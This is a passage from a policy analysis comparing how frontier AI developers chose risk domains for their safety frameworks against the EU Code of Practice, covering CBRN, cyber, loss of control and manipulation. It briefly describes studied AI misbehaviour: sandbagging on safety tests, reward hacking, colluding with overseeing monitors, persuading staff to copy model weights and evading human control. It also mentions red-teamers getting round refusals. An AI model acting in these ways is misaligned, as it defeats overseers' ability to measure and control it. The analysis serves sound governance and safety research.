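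In August 2024, METR found four threats in all three frameworks: help with biological weapons, cyber offence, autonomous replication and automated AI research. The companies were not working independently, so this agreement does not confirm that they had found the right risks. A mistake or omission in the 2023 list could have passed into several policies.

### Anthropic's rewrite of October 2024

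In its rewritten policy, Anthropic changed how it treated three capabilities, and explained each change.

**Autonomous replication** stopped being a trigger for stronger safeguards. Under the 2023 policy, a model would have crossed the threshold by passing half of a set of tasks that would each take a human expert roughly two to eight hours. A model passed a task if it succeeded at least once in ten tries. One sample task was to write a simple worm (a self-spreading program) that would infect poorly secured machines on a test network.

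The rewrite replaced this threshold with a "checkpoint", which a model reaches when it can do a wide range of software engineering tasks of similar length by itself. Anthropic would then test the model further and prepare stronger safeguards faster, but would not automatically have to apply them. It explained that it had set the original threshold to have one in place while it learned more about the threats, and that it now believed replication at the level it had first considered did not call for the stronger safeguards. The threshold for one of the two dangers in the 2023 policy had therefore been provisional, although Anthropic still regarded highly autonomous models as a serious concern.

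In 2024, Anthropic made **AI research and development** a full threshold. In 2023, it had mentioned this domain only as an early guess about a later safety level. A model crosses the threshold if it can fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at Anthropic, or if it causes a dramatic acceleration in AI progress. Anthropic defined that acceleration as two years of average progress in one year, measured in effective compute.

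To estimate average progress, Anthropic multiplied the yearly growth in training compute (4.2 times) by the gains from better algorithms (2.8 times) and from improvements after training (3 times), which gives about 35 times a year. Two years of progress in one would therefore be a factor of 35², or 1,225, which Anthropic rounded to 1,000. Anthropic added the threshold because AI could start to advance faster than the company could evaluate and address new risks. Automated AI research might also be an early sign that models could automate research in other fields.

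Anthropic moved cyber operations to a separate list of capabilities that needed investigation and might need stronger safeguards. It said that the right threshold and safeguards were not yet clear, and that stronger safeguards might prove unnecessary because, for example, similar capabilities could help defenders. But it said a model could greatly increase the number of people able to cause damage with CBRN weapons, and it saw "no clear reason to expect an offsetting improvement in defensive capabilities".

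This comparison of attack and defence is a better reason for choosing a domain than the two that Anthropic had given in 2023, because it concerns the danger itself. But Anthropic still used the old reasoning. It said that its next set of thresholds, which it was still developing, might not cover all possible risks and would give priority to capabilities likely to emerge earlier. In a footnote, it said that it had left out highly persuasive models because it did not understand this capability well enough. The company based its priorities partly on commissioned research and the views of outside experts. In the rewritten policy, Anthropic still aims to prevent catastrophic harm but no longer quantifies it.

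### Does choosing what can be measured bias the list?

Choosing risk domains by how much model testing can reveal about them creates a bias against harms that depend heavily on how people and institutions use AI. Shevlane and colleagues excluded "structural risks", which depend especially on how an AI system interacts with social, political and economic forces, because testing a model reveals less about them. That exclusion was reasonable in a paper about testing models, but it becomes a bias when a company uses a similar list to decide which catastrophic risks its main safety policy will cover.

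*The AI risk repository* (2024), a database and taxonomy of AI risks, groups situational awareness, cyber offence, deception, persuasion, weapons acquisition, strategic planning and self-proliferation in one subdomain (7.2) of a much wider classification. Comparing such a list with the full classification shows that the companies were choosing from a small part of the field. It does not show that they chose badly, because a risk's place in a catalogue does not indicate its size.

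The severity floors have a similar effect. For Shevlane and colleagues, a risk could count as extreme if it might kill tens of thousands of people, cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, or badly disrupt the social and political order. Their examples of such disruption included war between states and a significant erosion in the quality of public discourse. Anthropic and OpenAI instead based their floors on money and physical harm. A model that did lasting damage to a country's elections might not reach either company's floor, because the harm is hard to express in deaths or dollars.

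Developers included some risks that were hard to measure. Anthropic put biological weapons first although it called the tests "fundamentally difficult". OpenAI included persuasion and set a threshold at content as persuasive as a "country-wide change agent", which would be very hard to test. Still, Anthropic made weaker commitments on cyber operations and persuasion when it was unsure about them, and OpenAI later did the same with nuclear weapons. A company could also treat uncertainty as a reason for more caution. OpenAI now does this with "sandbagging", when a model performs worse on safety tests than it would in real use. If the company cannot design tests that get around the problem, it will assume a conservative upper bound on what the model can do.

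There are still good reasons to keep the list short. Thorough testing takes time and specialist staff. Anthropic found that testing every three months forced its teams to prioritise frequent tests over more comprehensive ones, so it lengthened the interval to six months. OpenAI wanted to "go deep" in its four categories and test for any possible worst case. The frameworks can also require a company to delay or halt a model, and a company is more likely to honour that commitment if the trigger is clear. It is hard to say what test result should stop a release when the harm depends mostly on social conditions.

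OpenAI's version of this argument does not fully account for how dangers can combine. Shevlane and colleagues expected the riskiest scenarios to involve several dangerous capabilities at once, and noted that users, hired workers or other AI systems can sometimes supply capabilities a model lacks. A model with moderate scores in cybersecurity, persuasion and autonomy might therefore be more dangerous than any one score suggests. OpenAI recognised that its categories could interact, but graded them separately.

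A short list of risk domains is therefore useful for deciding what to test, but it is a poor guide to which large harms are possible. The developers mostly presented their lists as incomplete, and OpenAI had a process for finding unknown unknowns. Such a process only helps if a company is willing to add risks it cannot yet measure, and OpenAI's next framework made it harder to add them.

### OpenAI's criteria of April 2025

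OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) came out after the period compared here, but it turns much of the earlier reasoning about which risks to choose into explicit criteria. OpenAI now treats a capability as a "Tracked Category", with thresholds and required safeguards, if it creates a risk that meets all five criteria in the table. Meta's *Frontier AI Framework* partly informed these criteria.

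| OpenAI's criterion | What it requires | Closest characteristic in the Code |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible | An identifiable causal path from frontier AI to severe harm | Actual or reasonably foreseeable harm, as one form of impact on the market |
| Measurable | Tests that closely track the potential for the harm | None |
| Severe | A plausible threat model involving death or grave injury for thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | Significant impact on the EU market, with no figure |
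| Net new | An outcome that people could not achieve at that scale or cost with, for example, the tools of 2021 and no frontier AI | Specific to high-impact capabilities |
| Instantaneous or irremediable | Severe harm that people feel immediately, or that no feasible measure could remedy | Speed and irreversibility, which are contributing characteristics only |

Biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement met the criteria. OpenAI split up its old model autonomy category. It now tracks self-improvement because this could rapidly accelerate AI capabilities, a risk it considers plausible, net new and potentially irremediable. It made autonomous replication a "Research Category", which it studies but does not yet track, because the threat models for replication were not mature enough. Six months earlier, Anthropic had similarly replaced its threshold for replication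 with one for AI research.

OpenAI also made nuclear and radiological risks a Research Category and removed persuasion from the framework. It acknowledged that nuclear risks were probably much more severe than radiological ones, but said that nobody could fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting. It also pointed to physical barriers such as the difficulty of getting fissile material. The decision shows that a very severe risk can miss the list partly because a company cannot study it properly.

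The Code has no such filter. A Signatory asks whether a risk is systemic before considering how to measure it. A harm that builds up slowly and could eventually be repaired by society would fail OpenAI's last criterion but could still be systemic under the Code. The Code also takes into account a model's reach and the possibility of chain reactions, which are not among OpenAI's criteria.

OpenAI's test is broader than the Code's in one respect. It compares a model with the tools people had before frontier AI, so a danger stays "net new" even after many companies' models can cause it. In 2023, Anthropic similarly excluded other companies' language models from its baseline to avoid a "race to the bottom", in which each developer could excuse a dangerous model by pointing to its rivals' models. Under the Code, by contrast, a danger outside the four specified risks may no longer count as systemic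 once weaker models can cause it too.

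## Did the chosen domains cover the risks the Code names?

By the end of 2024, OpenAI was the only one of the five developers with a category for each of the Code's four specified risks. None of the others had a category for manipulation, and their coverage of the remaining three was uneven.

| Specified risk | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Magic | NAVER |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBRN | Yes, in both versions | Yes | Biological thresholds only | Biological only | Biochemical weapons, as an example of misuse |
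| Cyber offence | Part of misuse in 2023; no threshold in 2024 | Yes, but the lowest level ignores vulnerability discovery | Yes | Yes | Not named |
| Loss of control | As replication in 2023; as AI research in 2024 | As model autonomy | As misuse of autonomous models, and AI research | As replication and AI research | Named, but no capability threshold |
| Harmful manipulation | No | Yes, as persuasion | No | No | Not named |

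Even a domain with the same name as one of the Code's risks could be narrower in scope.

### CBRN

Anthropic and OpenAI covered all four kinds of weapon. OpenAI graded models by how much help they gave and to whom. A model at the low level is about as useful as a textbook or search engine. At the medium level, it gives experts meaningful help in creating a known threat. At the high level, it gives that help to anyone with basic training, such as an introductory university biology course, or enables an expert to develop a new threat. At the critical level, it can help anyone create a known threat, help an expert develop a highly dangerous new one, or complete the whole process itself through connected laboratory equipment.

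Anthropic's October 2024 threshold was close to OpenAI's high level. A model would cross it if it significantly helped people with, for example, an undergraduate science degree to make or obtain CBRN weapons and use them. Google DeepMind had thresholds only for biology, although it was already testing for chemical, radiological and nuclear risks.

None of these thresholds covered accidents, which are part of the Code's definition. In 2023, Anthropic defined its misuse threshold by "deliberately-caused" harm, and the other two companies referred to help with creating threats. If a legitimate laboratory followed a model's faulty instructions and released a pathogen, the accident would fit the Code's definition but none of the three companies' thresholds. The same tests of biological knowledge could help assess the risk of both misuse and accidents, but the safeguards would differ, because vetting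 users for bad intentions does little to prevent honest mistakes.

Coverage of CBRN risks remains uneven under the Code. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, the public summary of how the company follows the Code, defines CBRN risk almost exactly as the Code does, including accidents. But its upper two tiers describe only chemical and biological threats, and OpenAI is still developing its threat models for nuclear and radiological ones. This may still satisfy the Code, which requires tiers for CBRN as a whole, not for each kind of weapon.

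### Cyber offence

OpenAI's assessment for its lowest cyber risk level left out vulnerability discovery, while the Code gives automated vulnerability discovery as its first example of how a model could make attackers more dangerous. A model stayed at "low" if it could help attackers only with tasks other than programming, such as translation, and could not meaningfully carry out parts of an attack. OpenAI left out vulnerability discovery deliberately, reasoning that the harm comes more from building an exploit and using it against a target than from finding the flaw.

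The tasks that defined the medium level also left out vulnerability discovery. A model would reach that level by, for instance, more than doubling an attacker's speed at turning a known exploit into an attack. Vulnerability discovery counted only at the high level, for models that could find and develop valuable exploits against well-defended targets without human help, so a model that found large numbers of ordinary flaws might have stayed at "low". OpenAI argued that weaker detection tools were already cheaply available and did not remove a real obstacle for attackers. This was reasonable for single flaws, but OpenAI gave less weight to what an attacker could do with thousands of them.

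The omission was narrower in practice than in the definitions. One of OpenAI's sample tests compared how many bugs security professionals found with and without a GPT model when examining misconfigured web servers. In April 2025, OpenAI rewrote the high threshold to include automating the discovery and exploitation of "operationally relevant vulnerabilities".

Anthropic had the opposite problem in 2024, when it defined cyber offence broadly but made only a weak commitment. Its definition included discovering new "zero-day" exploit chains, which are attacks built on flaws unknown to the software's maker. Anthropic promised to test for such abilities before or after deployment, consult experts and document any salient results. However, it set no threshold, so no test result would automatically have required stronger safeguards. The Code requires Signatories to have measurable tiers for cyber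 offence.

### Loss of control

The developers mostly considered loss of control in terms of abilities, asking whether a model could copy itself, work for long periods without help or do AI research. The Code's definition also refers to what a model tends to do, such as deceiving people, seeking power or resisting changes to its goals. These propensities can vary independently of ability, so a very capable model might reliably accept correction while a weaker one might resist it but lack the means to succeed.

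Anthropic's 2023 tests for autonomy would have revealed little about the model's propensities. Each of the five sample tasks tested whether the model could reach an explicit goal. One required the model to steal other people's access codes by setting up a working copy of Anthropic's service at a misspelled web address. Anthropic planned to train the test model to be as helpful and corrigible (open to correction) as possible so that it would not refuse. This is a good way to measure ability, but it would also suppress any tendency to resist.

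Anthropic left that problem for later safety levels. Its early sketch of safeguards for more advanced models included an "affirmative case" that the models would not try to undermine its safety measures on their own initiative. A year later, Anthropic expected to require a similar case for models that could automate AI research.

OpenAI went somewhat further. It wanted dependable evidence that a model with critical abilities would not start critical-risk tasks unless explicitly told to, which is a condition on propensity. Its sample tests also included reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score by exploiting a flaw in the task instead of doing it. But OpenAI put its deception tests under persuasion, where they mainly measured whether a model could fool people. One would test whether a model could persuade employees to copy its weights to a new location.

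Google DeepMind treated autonomy as a form of misuse and postponed work on misaligned AI. Of the five, only NAVER named a risk domain "loss of control", but it set no capability threshold for it.

It makes sense to start with ability because a model that cannot keep itself running outside its developer's servers will not escape, whatever its tendencies. A clear failure on an ability test therefore rules out a whole class of scenarios. This argument weakens as models become more capable, and it fails if a model can hide what it can do. In 2025, OpenAI began studying two areas that it defined by both "ability and propensity": sandbagging, and undermining safeguards (for example, when a model colludes with the AI models that oversee it).

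The Code is less demanding on propensities than its definition of loss of control suggests. Under Measure 4.1, a Signatory must base its risk tiers on capabilities and "may additionally" use propensities. A Signatory could therefore rely largely on capability tests, as OpenAI does in its tiers for loss of control. These range from a model that deceives only in narrow, heavily prompted situations to one that can evade human control without monitors reliably noticing. OpenAI describes the tiers as exploratory, except where they concern AI self-improvement.

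### Harmful manipulation

OpenAI planned to track persuasion from the start, listing it among the intended risk areas in its update for the 2023 UK summit. Aleksander Madry, who led OpenAI's Preparedness team, called the area "individualized persuasion" in a statement to the US Senate while the company was still writing its framework.

The published category was broader. It covered any content, including live conversation, that convinces people to change their beliefs or act on them. OpenAI argued that strong persuasion is rare because it takes a lot of human work, such as a one-to-one conversation or a polished podcast. A model could make all content up to its own level of ability almost free. OpenAI therefore graded models against human persuaders:

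- **Low:** as persuasive as a low-quality article.
- **Medium:** as persuasive as typical human content, such as an opinion piece in a reputable newspaper.
- **High:** as persuasive as a "country-wide change agent", with possible dramatic effects on elections.
- **Critical:** able to convince almost anyone to act against their natural interest.

One sample test came close to the Code's concern with long conversations. Participants would talk over a long period with a digital "friend", either a model or a real person, and testers would compare how far their political beliefs shifted. Other tests measured donations to charity and responses to phishing emails. OpenAI used persuasion to illustrate how its framework would work. In that example, a newly trained model scores high on persuasion. The company protects the model from theft by groups such as foreign disinformation operations and doesn't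 release it until safeguards lower the score to medium.

Neither Anthropic nor Google DeepMind had anything comparable. Anthropic's usage policy banned using its models to spread misinformation, but none of the company's thresholds covered persuasive ability.

In its February 2025 progress report for the French summit, OpenAI still listed persuasion among the risks it evaluated, but it removed the category two months later. OpenAI explained that the framework was only for severe harms and that persuasion did not fit its criteria. It also believed that many of the problems needed solutions "at a systemic or societal level", and cited its work with C2PA, which develops ways to record where digital content came from, and its support for state bills on the subject in Florida and California. In its announcement, OpenAI said it would handle persuasion through its rules for model behaviour, limits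 on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse.

These measures deal with how people use a model. None of them would stop the release of a model for being too persuasive, as the 2023 framework could have. OpenAI had described a model at the critical level of persuasion as a potential weapon for controlling nation-states. When it dropped the category, it did not explain why that danger no longer counted as severe.

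One AI safety researcher, speaking anonymously to Fortune (2025), thought it reasonable to deal with malicious persuasion through terms of service. The researcher said that persuasion was hard to evaluate before deployment and more amorphous than the risk of a model helping with a biological attack or cyberattack. Fortune also reported that some Members of the European Parliament worried that the latest draft of the Code had downgraded its requirements in this area.

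The final Code made harmful manipulation one of the four compulsory risks in July 2025. Google DeepMind added it to its main safety framework later that year. The Future of Life Institute's comparison of company policies lists Google DeepMind's three misuse domains as CBRN, cyber and harmful manipulation.

Anthropic and OpenAI have each written a separate document to meet legal requirements. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy now has thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and automated research and development. Its Frontier Compliance Framework, published to comply with a Californian law on frontier AI, also covers cyber offence, radiological and nuclear threats, and harmful manipulation. OpenAI uses its Frontier Governance Framework to comply with both the Californian law and the Code, but says its Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation"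 for the most serious risks.

OpenAI's treatment of manipulation falls short of the Code's wording, which requires both risk estimates and measurable tiers. OpenAI estimates probability and severity for the other three risks, but it is "still in the early stages" of developing an approach to manipulation and gives no tiers for it. It argues that monitoring after release often works better than testing beforehand, especially against influence operations. The Code requires such monitoring in addition to estimates and tiers. The full framework that OpenAI gives the AI Office may contain more detail.

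OpenAI's definition also has a different emphasis, with influence operations, election interference and other coordinated campaigns as its examples. The Code's definition extends to manipulating high-stakes decision-makers and to long conversations in which people cannot reasonably detect the influence. OpenAI's 2023 "digital friend" test would suit that part of the definition quite well.

Companies that have signed the Code are still working out how to assess the risk of harmful manipulation. A taskforce of these companies discussed how to identify manipulation scenarios at its third meeting, according to *PAI Code of Practice meeting addresses AI risk forecasting and harmful manipulation*, a report by the digital policy project CADE.

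### Who looked beyond the list?

OpenAI had the most developed process for finding risks outside its categories. The Preparedness team, which also ran the company's tests, was responsible for monitoring "unknown unknowns" and making the case for any new category. Under the 2023 framework, a proposed change would go through four steps:

1. The team includes the case in its monthly report, with proposed wording and the evidence for and against.
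2. The Safety Advisory Group, with members from across the company, assesses it.
3. OpenAI's leadership decides.
4. The board may review the decision and reverse it.

If a severe risk developed quickly, the team could ask for a faster review. Madry called the search a "dedicated workstream", so OpenAI intended it to be more than an occasional review.

OpenAI had a team that searched for new risks on a regular schedule and had a way to bring its findings to decision-makers. The schedule was more demanding than the Code's, which lets a Signatory go months between full assessments. But the team had no list of harms to work through, and it looked only for catastrophic risks. OpenAI named only two main sources of ideas, new research and observed misuse. Its sample scorecard had a row for unknown unknowns, rated "low" before and after safeguards, though it is hard to see how anyone could rate a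 risk before identifying it.

There is little evidence that the process changed the list. The April 2025 revision was the first since December 2023, according to Axios' *OpenAI updates its system for evaluating AI risks* (2025), so OpenAI added no category to the published framework for sixteen months. The team may have considered and rejected candidates, but the company's monthly reports were internal.

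In the revision, OpenAI introduced five Research Categories. Nuclear and radiological threats, long-range autonomy, and autonomous replication came from dividing older categories. The other two, sandbagging and undermining safeguards, previously had no categories of their own, so they are the best candidates for risks found through the search for unknown unknowns. But they are mainly ways for tests and safeguards to fail, not new kinds of harm. OpenAI credited the revision to its experience, its threat modelling, outside consultations and other companies' frameworks, and did not mention the search. In place of the search, it now describes a "holistic risk assessment process" and periodic reviews of its Tracked Categories.

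Anthropic's rewritten policy required the company to make a "compelling case" that it was not overlooking any threat model that carried substantial risk. It had to do this whenever a model was notably more capable than the last one it had fully assessed. This is a higher standard than OpenAI's, whose team only had to report a risk if it found one.

The promise can be read broadly or narrowly. The narrower reading fits the structure of the text better, because the promise appears in a requirement to map threat models "for each capability threshold", and Anthropic had only two thresholds, for CBRN weapons and AI research. On that reading, the company had to show that it had not missed an important route to a biological attack, for example, but did not have to look for catastrophes unrelated to either threshold. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy,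 would decide whether the company had made a good enough case.

Anthropic also promised to update its list of thresholds to consider additional risks once a model reached its checkpoint for autonomous software engineering. It has since added a threshold for misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, which it did not have in 2024. Anthropic does not attribute the addition to either promise in its current summary of its commitments.

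In 2025, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation and, on an exploratory basis, misalignment to its framework. Only manipulation was a new subject, because the company had announced in 2024 that it would address misaligned AI later. By the time it added manipulation, the Code already required Signatories to assess that risk, so the requirement is at least as likely to explain the addition as an open-ended search for risks.

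### Harm that AI causes indirectly

The Code's open-ended search covers harms that the 2023 and 2024 frameworks barely addressed, including discrimination, loss of privacy, damage to democratic processes and harm to public mental health. MediaLaws' *AI Code of Practice 2nd draft analysis* reports that, under the second draft, Signatories looking for additional systemic risks would have considered similarly broad ones, such as surveillance and large-scale harm to public health or human agency. MediaLaws objected that providers would have wide discretion, for instance in deciding whether election interference was serious enough to count. The final Code leaves similar discretion over risks outside the specified four.

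In 2023, Anthropic excluded most such harms by definition, mainly because its policy covered only catastrophes that a model causes directly. The link from model to harm is short when an attacker uses the model's instructions to build a weapon. But if millions of people get their news from chatbots and trust in elections declines over several years, politicians, newspapers and social media also play a part. Even if the damage were enormous, Anthropic would have classed it among the "broader societal processes" outside its policy.

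The exclusion meant that these risks could not trigger Anthropic's commitment to pause training, which covered only risks within the policy. A directness test has some merit for such a drastic step, because it reserves a pause for cases in which holding back one model would probably prevent the harm. But many large social harms have several contributors, and each can blame the others. The developer of a very popular chatbot may also be better placed than anyone else to notice a small effect across millions of users.

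In 2024, Anthropic still dealt with these harms outside the policy. Its usage policy covered misinformation, hateful behaviour and fraud, and the company continued to research wider social effects.

OpenAI's 2023 framework was not limited to direct harms. The high risk level in its persuasion category explicitly covered effects on elections, so the framework included some of the democratic harms that Anthropic left out. It had no category for discrimination or privacy.

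### An example: chatbots and public mental health

Suppose long conversations with a popular chatbot make some vulnerable users more isolated, depressed or delusional. Each case harms one person, but the chatbot has hundreds of millions of users. This example concerns only how each procedure would treat the risk. How often such harm occurs is an empirical question.

Signatories would almost certainly have to consider this risk under the Code. Appendix 1.1 names public mental health among the examples that they must draw upon. Several of the suggested research methods also suit the risk well, including surveys of vulnerable groups, expert interviews and reviews of past incidents. Once a model is on the market, the Signatory would also have user feedback and reports of serious incidents, which include serious harm to a person's mental health. A Signatory must report such an incident within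 15 days of learning that its model was involved.

Evidence from real use matters here because the harm may take weeks of conversation to develop, and a short pre-release test could easily miss it. CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency* reports that on 17 July 2026 the AI Office discussed with Signatories how information about real-world use could complement such tests.

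The Signatory would then have to decide whether the risk is systemic. Two of the three essential characteristics look easy to satisfy. Widespread harm to public health could have a significant impact on the EU market, and the effect could spread through companion apps and other products built on the model. The process might stop at the third, which requires the risk to be specific to high-impact capabilities. People can become attached to fairly simple chatbots, and a much weaker model might do similar damage. A Signatory could therefore argue that the harm comes from the product's popularity and design rather than from frontier capabilities.

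More advanced models may remember more about a user, adapt better to that person and hold more convincing conversations, so the most serious forms of the harm might appear only with them. But under the Code, a risk that merely grows with capabilities has a contributing characteristic, which is not enough by itself. The Signatory would also need evidence that frontier models create a materially different danger. The drafters named public mental health as an example, and Signatories agree to interpret the Code in light of its purpose. Both points favour including the risk. But the drafters also wanted the Commission to enforce the rules only for risks specific to the frontier. On the present wording, a Signatory without evidence of a materially different danger could probably drop the risk in good faith.

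Under Anthropic's 2023 policy, the risk would not meet the definition of catastrophic risk. The total harm might be large enough, but a user's existing illness, circumstances and relationships would all contribute, so it would be hard to show that the model had caused the harm directly. Even if the risk did meet the definition, it would fit neither of Anthropic's sources of catastrophe, because the user is not trying to cause large-scale harm and the model is not spreading on its own. Anthropic could respond through its usage rules, reporting channels or other safety research, but the risk would not affect whether it paused training.

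OpenAI's 2023 framework defined catastrophic risk to include "severe harm or death of many individuals" and did not require the model to be the direct cause, so widespread mental illness could qualify. But none of the framework's risk categories clearly covered it. The nearest is persuasion, where the digital "friend" test involves a long relationship with a chatbot. Testers would measure changes in the participant's political beliefs, not their health, so they could miss a model that made people unwell without changing their politics.

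The Preparedness team could have proposed a new category through the search for unknown unknowns. New research might have alerted it to the need, but monitoring for misuse might not have, since a lonely person who talks to a chatbot every night is using the product normally. The team would then have needed to persuade OpenAI's leadership and design a scale from low to critical. Since April 2025, OpenAI has studied emotional well-being outside the Preparedness Framework, and a gradual, treatable harm would probably not meet the framework's criteria for tracking.

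If a Signatory drops the risk from its list under the Code, part of it could still count as harmful manipulation. If the chatbot keeps large numbers of users talking by playing on their fear of being alone, in ways they cannot reasonably detect, the Signatory might have to assess the behaviour as a specified risk, whether or not it is specific to frontier capabilities. The difficulty would be the word "strategic" in the Code's definition, because a model may encourage dependence without anyone having planned it. In any case, the Signatory would have to report serious incidents and take them into account the next time it compiled its list.

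## What outside evidence did developers use?

The Code requires signatories to test their models, for instance on how well they answer virology questions. Signatories must also gather "model-independent information", which is evidence about the world, such as a history of failed biological attacks. This evidence stays useful whichever model a company releases next, and the Code suggests eight methods for gathering it.

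Developers used both kinds of evidence before 2025, but mostly to study risks they had already chosen. Outside evidence played a much smaller part in choosing those risks.

Some experiments produce evidence about both the model and the world. In an "uplift" study, testers compare a group that has an AI model with a group that has only the internet. The difference between the groups is evidence about the model, while the internet-only results also show how far people can get without AI. The Future of Life Institute's edition of the Code lists uplift studies as a form of model evaluation, but a company could reuse the internet-only results for later models if the tasks stayed comparable.

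### Expert judgement

Anthropic's *Frontier threats red teaming for AI safety* (2023) reports that, in the six months to July 2023, the company spent more than 150 hours with biosecurity specialists who tried to get dangerous biological information out of its model. ("Red teaming" means testing a system by acting as its adversary.) The work began with threat models that set out which information is dangerous, how an attacker would have to combine it, and how accurate and frequent the model's answers would need to be. The specialists then learned to get round the model's refusals, using a version without the monitoring tools that protected the public product.

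The model sometimes gave accurate, detailed answers at an expert's level. Such answers were rare in most, but not all, of the areas studied, and larger models were more capable. Anthropic concluded that a model without safeguards could speed up an attacker's work compared with the internet alone, and could enable some tasks that would otherwise be impossible. It thought both effects were probably small but growing fast, and worried that the risks could become real within two to three years. Changes to training reduced harmful answers, and automatic filters made it harder to collect the many pieces of information an attack requires.

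Anthropic's account describes no comparison group, so the claim about the internet seems to rest on expert judgement. The company said a comparison with a search engine would be a very important next experiment.

Anthropic published these findings two months before its first policy, which put biological weapons first among the misuse risks Anthropic would test for. The findings supported that priority but don't fully explain it, because Anthropic had picked biology as its test project before it had any results. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) later gave two reasons that don't depend on model tests: a virus can spread far beyond its first target, and cheaper DNA synthesis and standard laboratory kits have removed some of the material obstacles.

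In its 2023 policy, Anthropic also named outside experts on autonomy and security. Paul Christiano and ARC Evals advised on the tests for autonomous replication, which was ARC Evals' speciality. Researchers with a forthcoming study from RAND, an American research organisation, advised on protecting model weights from theft. Their advice shaped Anthropic's safeguards, not its list of risks. The Code has since cited RAND's report as guidance that Signatories can compare their own security against.

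One drawback of consulting experts field by field is that a biosecurity specialist, for example, can explain how an attack might work but is not especially well placed to judge whether biological weapons are a more urgent problem than election interference. In 2023, Anthropic consulted specialists in risks already on its list, so their advice was more likely to improve a threat model than to reveal a missing risk.

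Anthropic's October 2024 rewrite has a fuller account of how outside evidence influenced the choice of risks. Anthropic based its priorities on commissioned research reports, discussions with domain experts, input from expert forecasters, public research, internal discussions, and conversations with other companies through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. But it didn't name the reports or experts or describe their conclusions, so readers can't tell which source led to which decision. The conversations with other companies may help explain why the developers' lists were so alike.

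The other developers published less about their sources. Google DeepMind, for example, explained its choice of domains only by its own initial research.

### Two biology experiments in January 2024

Anthropic had suggested in 2023 that it might run controlled experiments, in which some participants would have a model and others would not. OpenAI and RAND each published one in January 2024. OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) reports a trial with 100 individuals. Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024), in *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, tested teams who played the part of attackers. ("LLM" stands for large language model, the technology behind chatbots.)

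| | OpenAI | Mouton and colleagues (RAND) |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 50 biologists with PhDs and laboratory experience; 50 people with at least one university biology course | 15 teams, most with a mix of skills in strategy, biology and language models |
| Comparison | Internet only, or internet plus GPT-4 | Internet only, or internet plus one of two unnamed models |
| Task | Five written tasks, one for each stage of creating a biological threat | A written plan for a biological attack |
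| Time | Up to five hours | Seven weeks, with up to 80 hours of work per person |
| Result | Small gains, not statistically significant | No statistically significant difference |

In OpenAI's study, graders scored answers on ten-point scales without knowing which came from people with GPT-4. GPT-4 raised average accuracy by 0.88 points for the experts and 0.25 for the students, and average completeness by 0.82 and 0.41 points. People with the model didn't work faster, and their answers were no more innovative. The experts had a research version of GPT-4 that did not refuse dangerous questions, so their gains are not directly comparable with the students'.

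OpenAI also counted how many people scored at least eight out of ten for accuracy, its threshold for increased concern. More people with GPT-4 reached that threshold on almost every task, but these differences were not significant either. With 100 participants, the study could detect only very large effects.

Some of the study's other limitations probably led it to understate the danger. Participants worked alone, and their version of GPT-4 could not browse the web or use other tools. The time limit seems to have mattered less, since only two people failed to finish. On the other hand, the study covered only information, and writing correct instructions is much easier than carrying them out in a laboratory.

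Each RAND team planned attacks for one of four invented groups, such as a doomsday cult or a private military company. Eight experts, four in biology and four in security, scored each plan from 1 to 9 for biological and operational feasibility. Mouton and colleagues combined the two scores with a geometric mean, which is the square root of their product. A plan with 9 for biology and 1 for operations would get 3, rather than the ordinary average of 5. The geometric mean suits these plans because excellent biology is of little use to a group that cannot deliver the weapon.

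Only four of the fifteen teams worked without a language model. Mouton and colleagues thought differences in the teams' skills and approaches probably affected the scores much more than access to a model did. They barred the teams from using the dark web, printed material and non-English sources.

OpenAI and RAND drew different lessons from similar results. RAND concluded that language models at the time could not help plan a biological attack. OpenAI thought that GPT-4 without refusals might help experts find information about biological threats. A non-significant result from a small study is weak evidence for either view, because such a study can miss a real effect. Walsh (2024), writing in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, thought that RAND might have overstated its conclusion, since it had tested only the ability to produce a plan.

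Anthropic and OpenAI were already tracking biological weapons before either study was published, so neither study can be the reason they started. OpenAI published its experiment six weeks after its framework and presented the experiment as a possible "tripwire" for a risk it already listed. Google DeepMind could have considered both studies before it published its framework in May, but it did not cite either as a reason for including biology.

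### What later studies found

Both experiments tested models from 2023, and later models have given people much more help with planning. Anthropic ran trials in which participants had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. People who used Claude 4 models without safeguards scored much higher than those who had only the internet, and their plans had substantially fewer critical failures.

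The evidence from real laboratories is less clear. In 2024, Anthropic ran a trial with basic laboratory procedures and saw no benefit from Claude, but the trial had only eight participants, and even those without the model did surprisingly well. Anthropic published the result in 2025, so it falls outside the baseline used here.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports a much larger randomised trial. Novices attempted laboratory tasks modelled on a genetic engineering workflow, and access to language models did not make them more likely to complete the workflow. This result is hard to interpret because so few people in either group succeeded. But those with language models started tasks more readily and got further through the procedures. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model, perhaps because manual skills are easier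 to learn from a demonstration than from text.

Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, found another explanation in the participants' conversations with the models, which had often given them wrong advice. Models from 2026 were more accurate, so a reassuring result from mid-2025 may already be out of date, as the 2024 results are.

### Misuse and incidents

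In its 2023 framework, OpenAI promised to build systems for monitoring and investigating real-world misuse. It planned to use the findings to update its tests and risk scores, and to look for risk categories it had missed. One sample measure was the share of users using a model for political persuasion.

This promise came from a wider belief in learning from use. In *Statement of Aleksander Mądry, Head of Preparedness, OpenAI*, Mądry (2023) described how releasing successively stronger models lets OpenAI learn from observed risks and misuse. In the talk *Preparedness @ OpenAI*, he argued that staff sitting in a room would never think of some risks, which become visible only when many people use the models.

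Misuse data is useful for finding harms that start small or happen often. It is less suited to catastrophes, since the first clear evidence may come too late. The frameworks were mainly about catastrophes, so misuse data was probably least informative about the risks for which developers most needed evidence.

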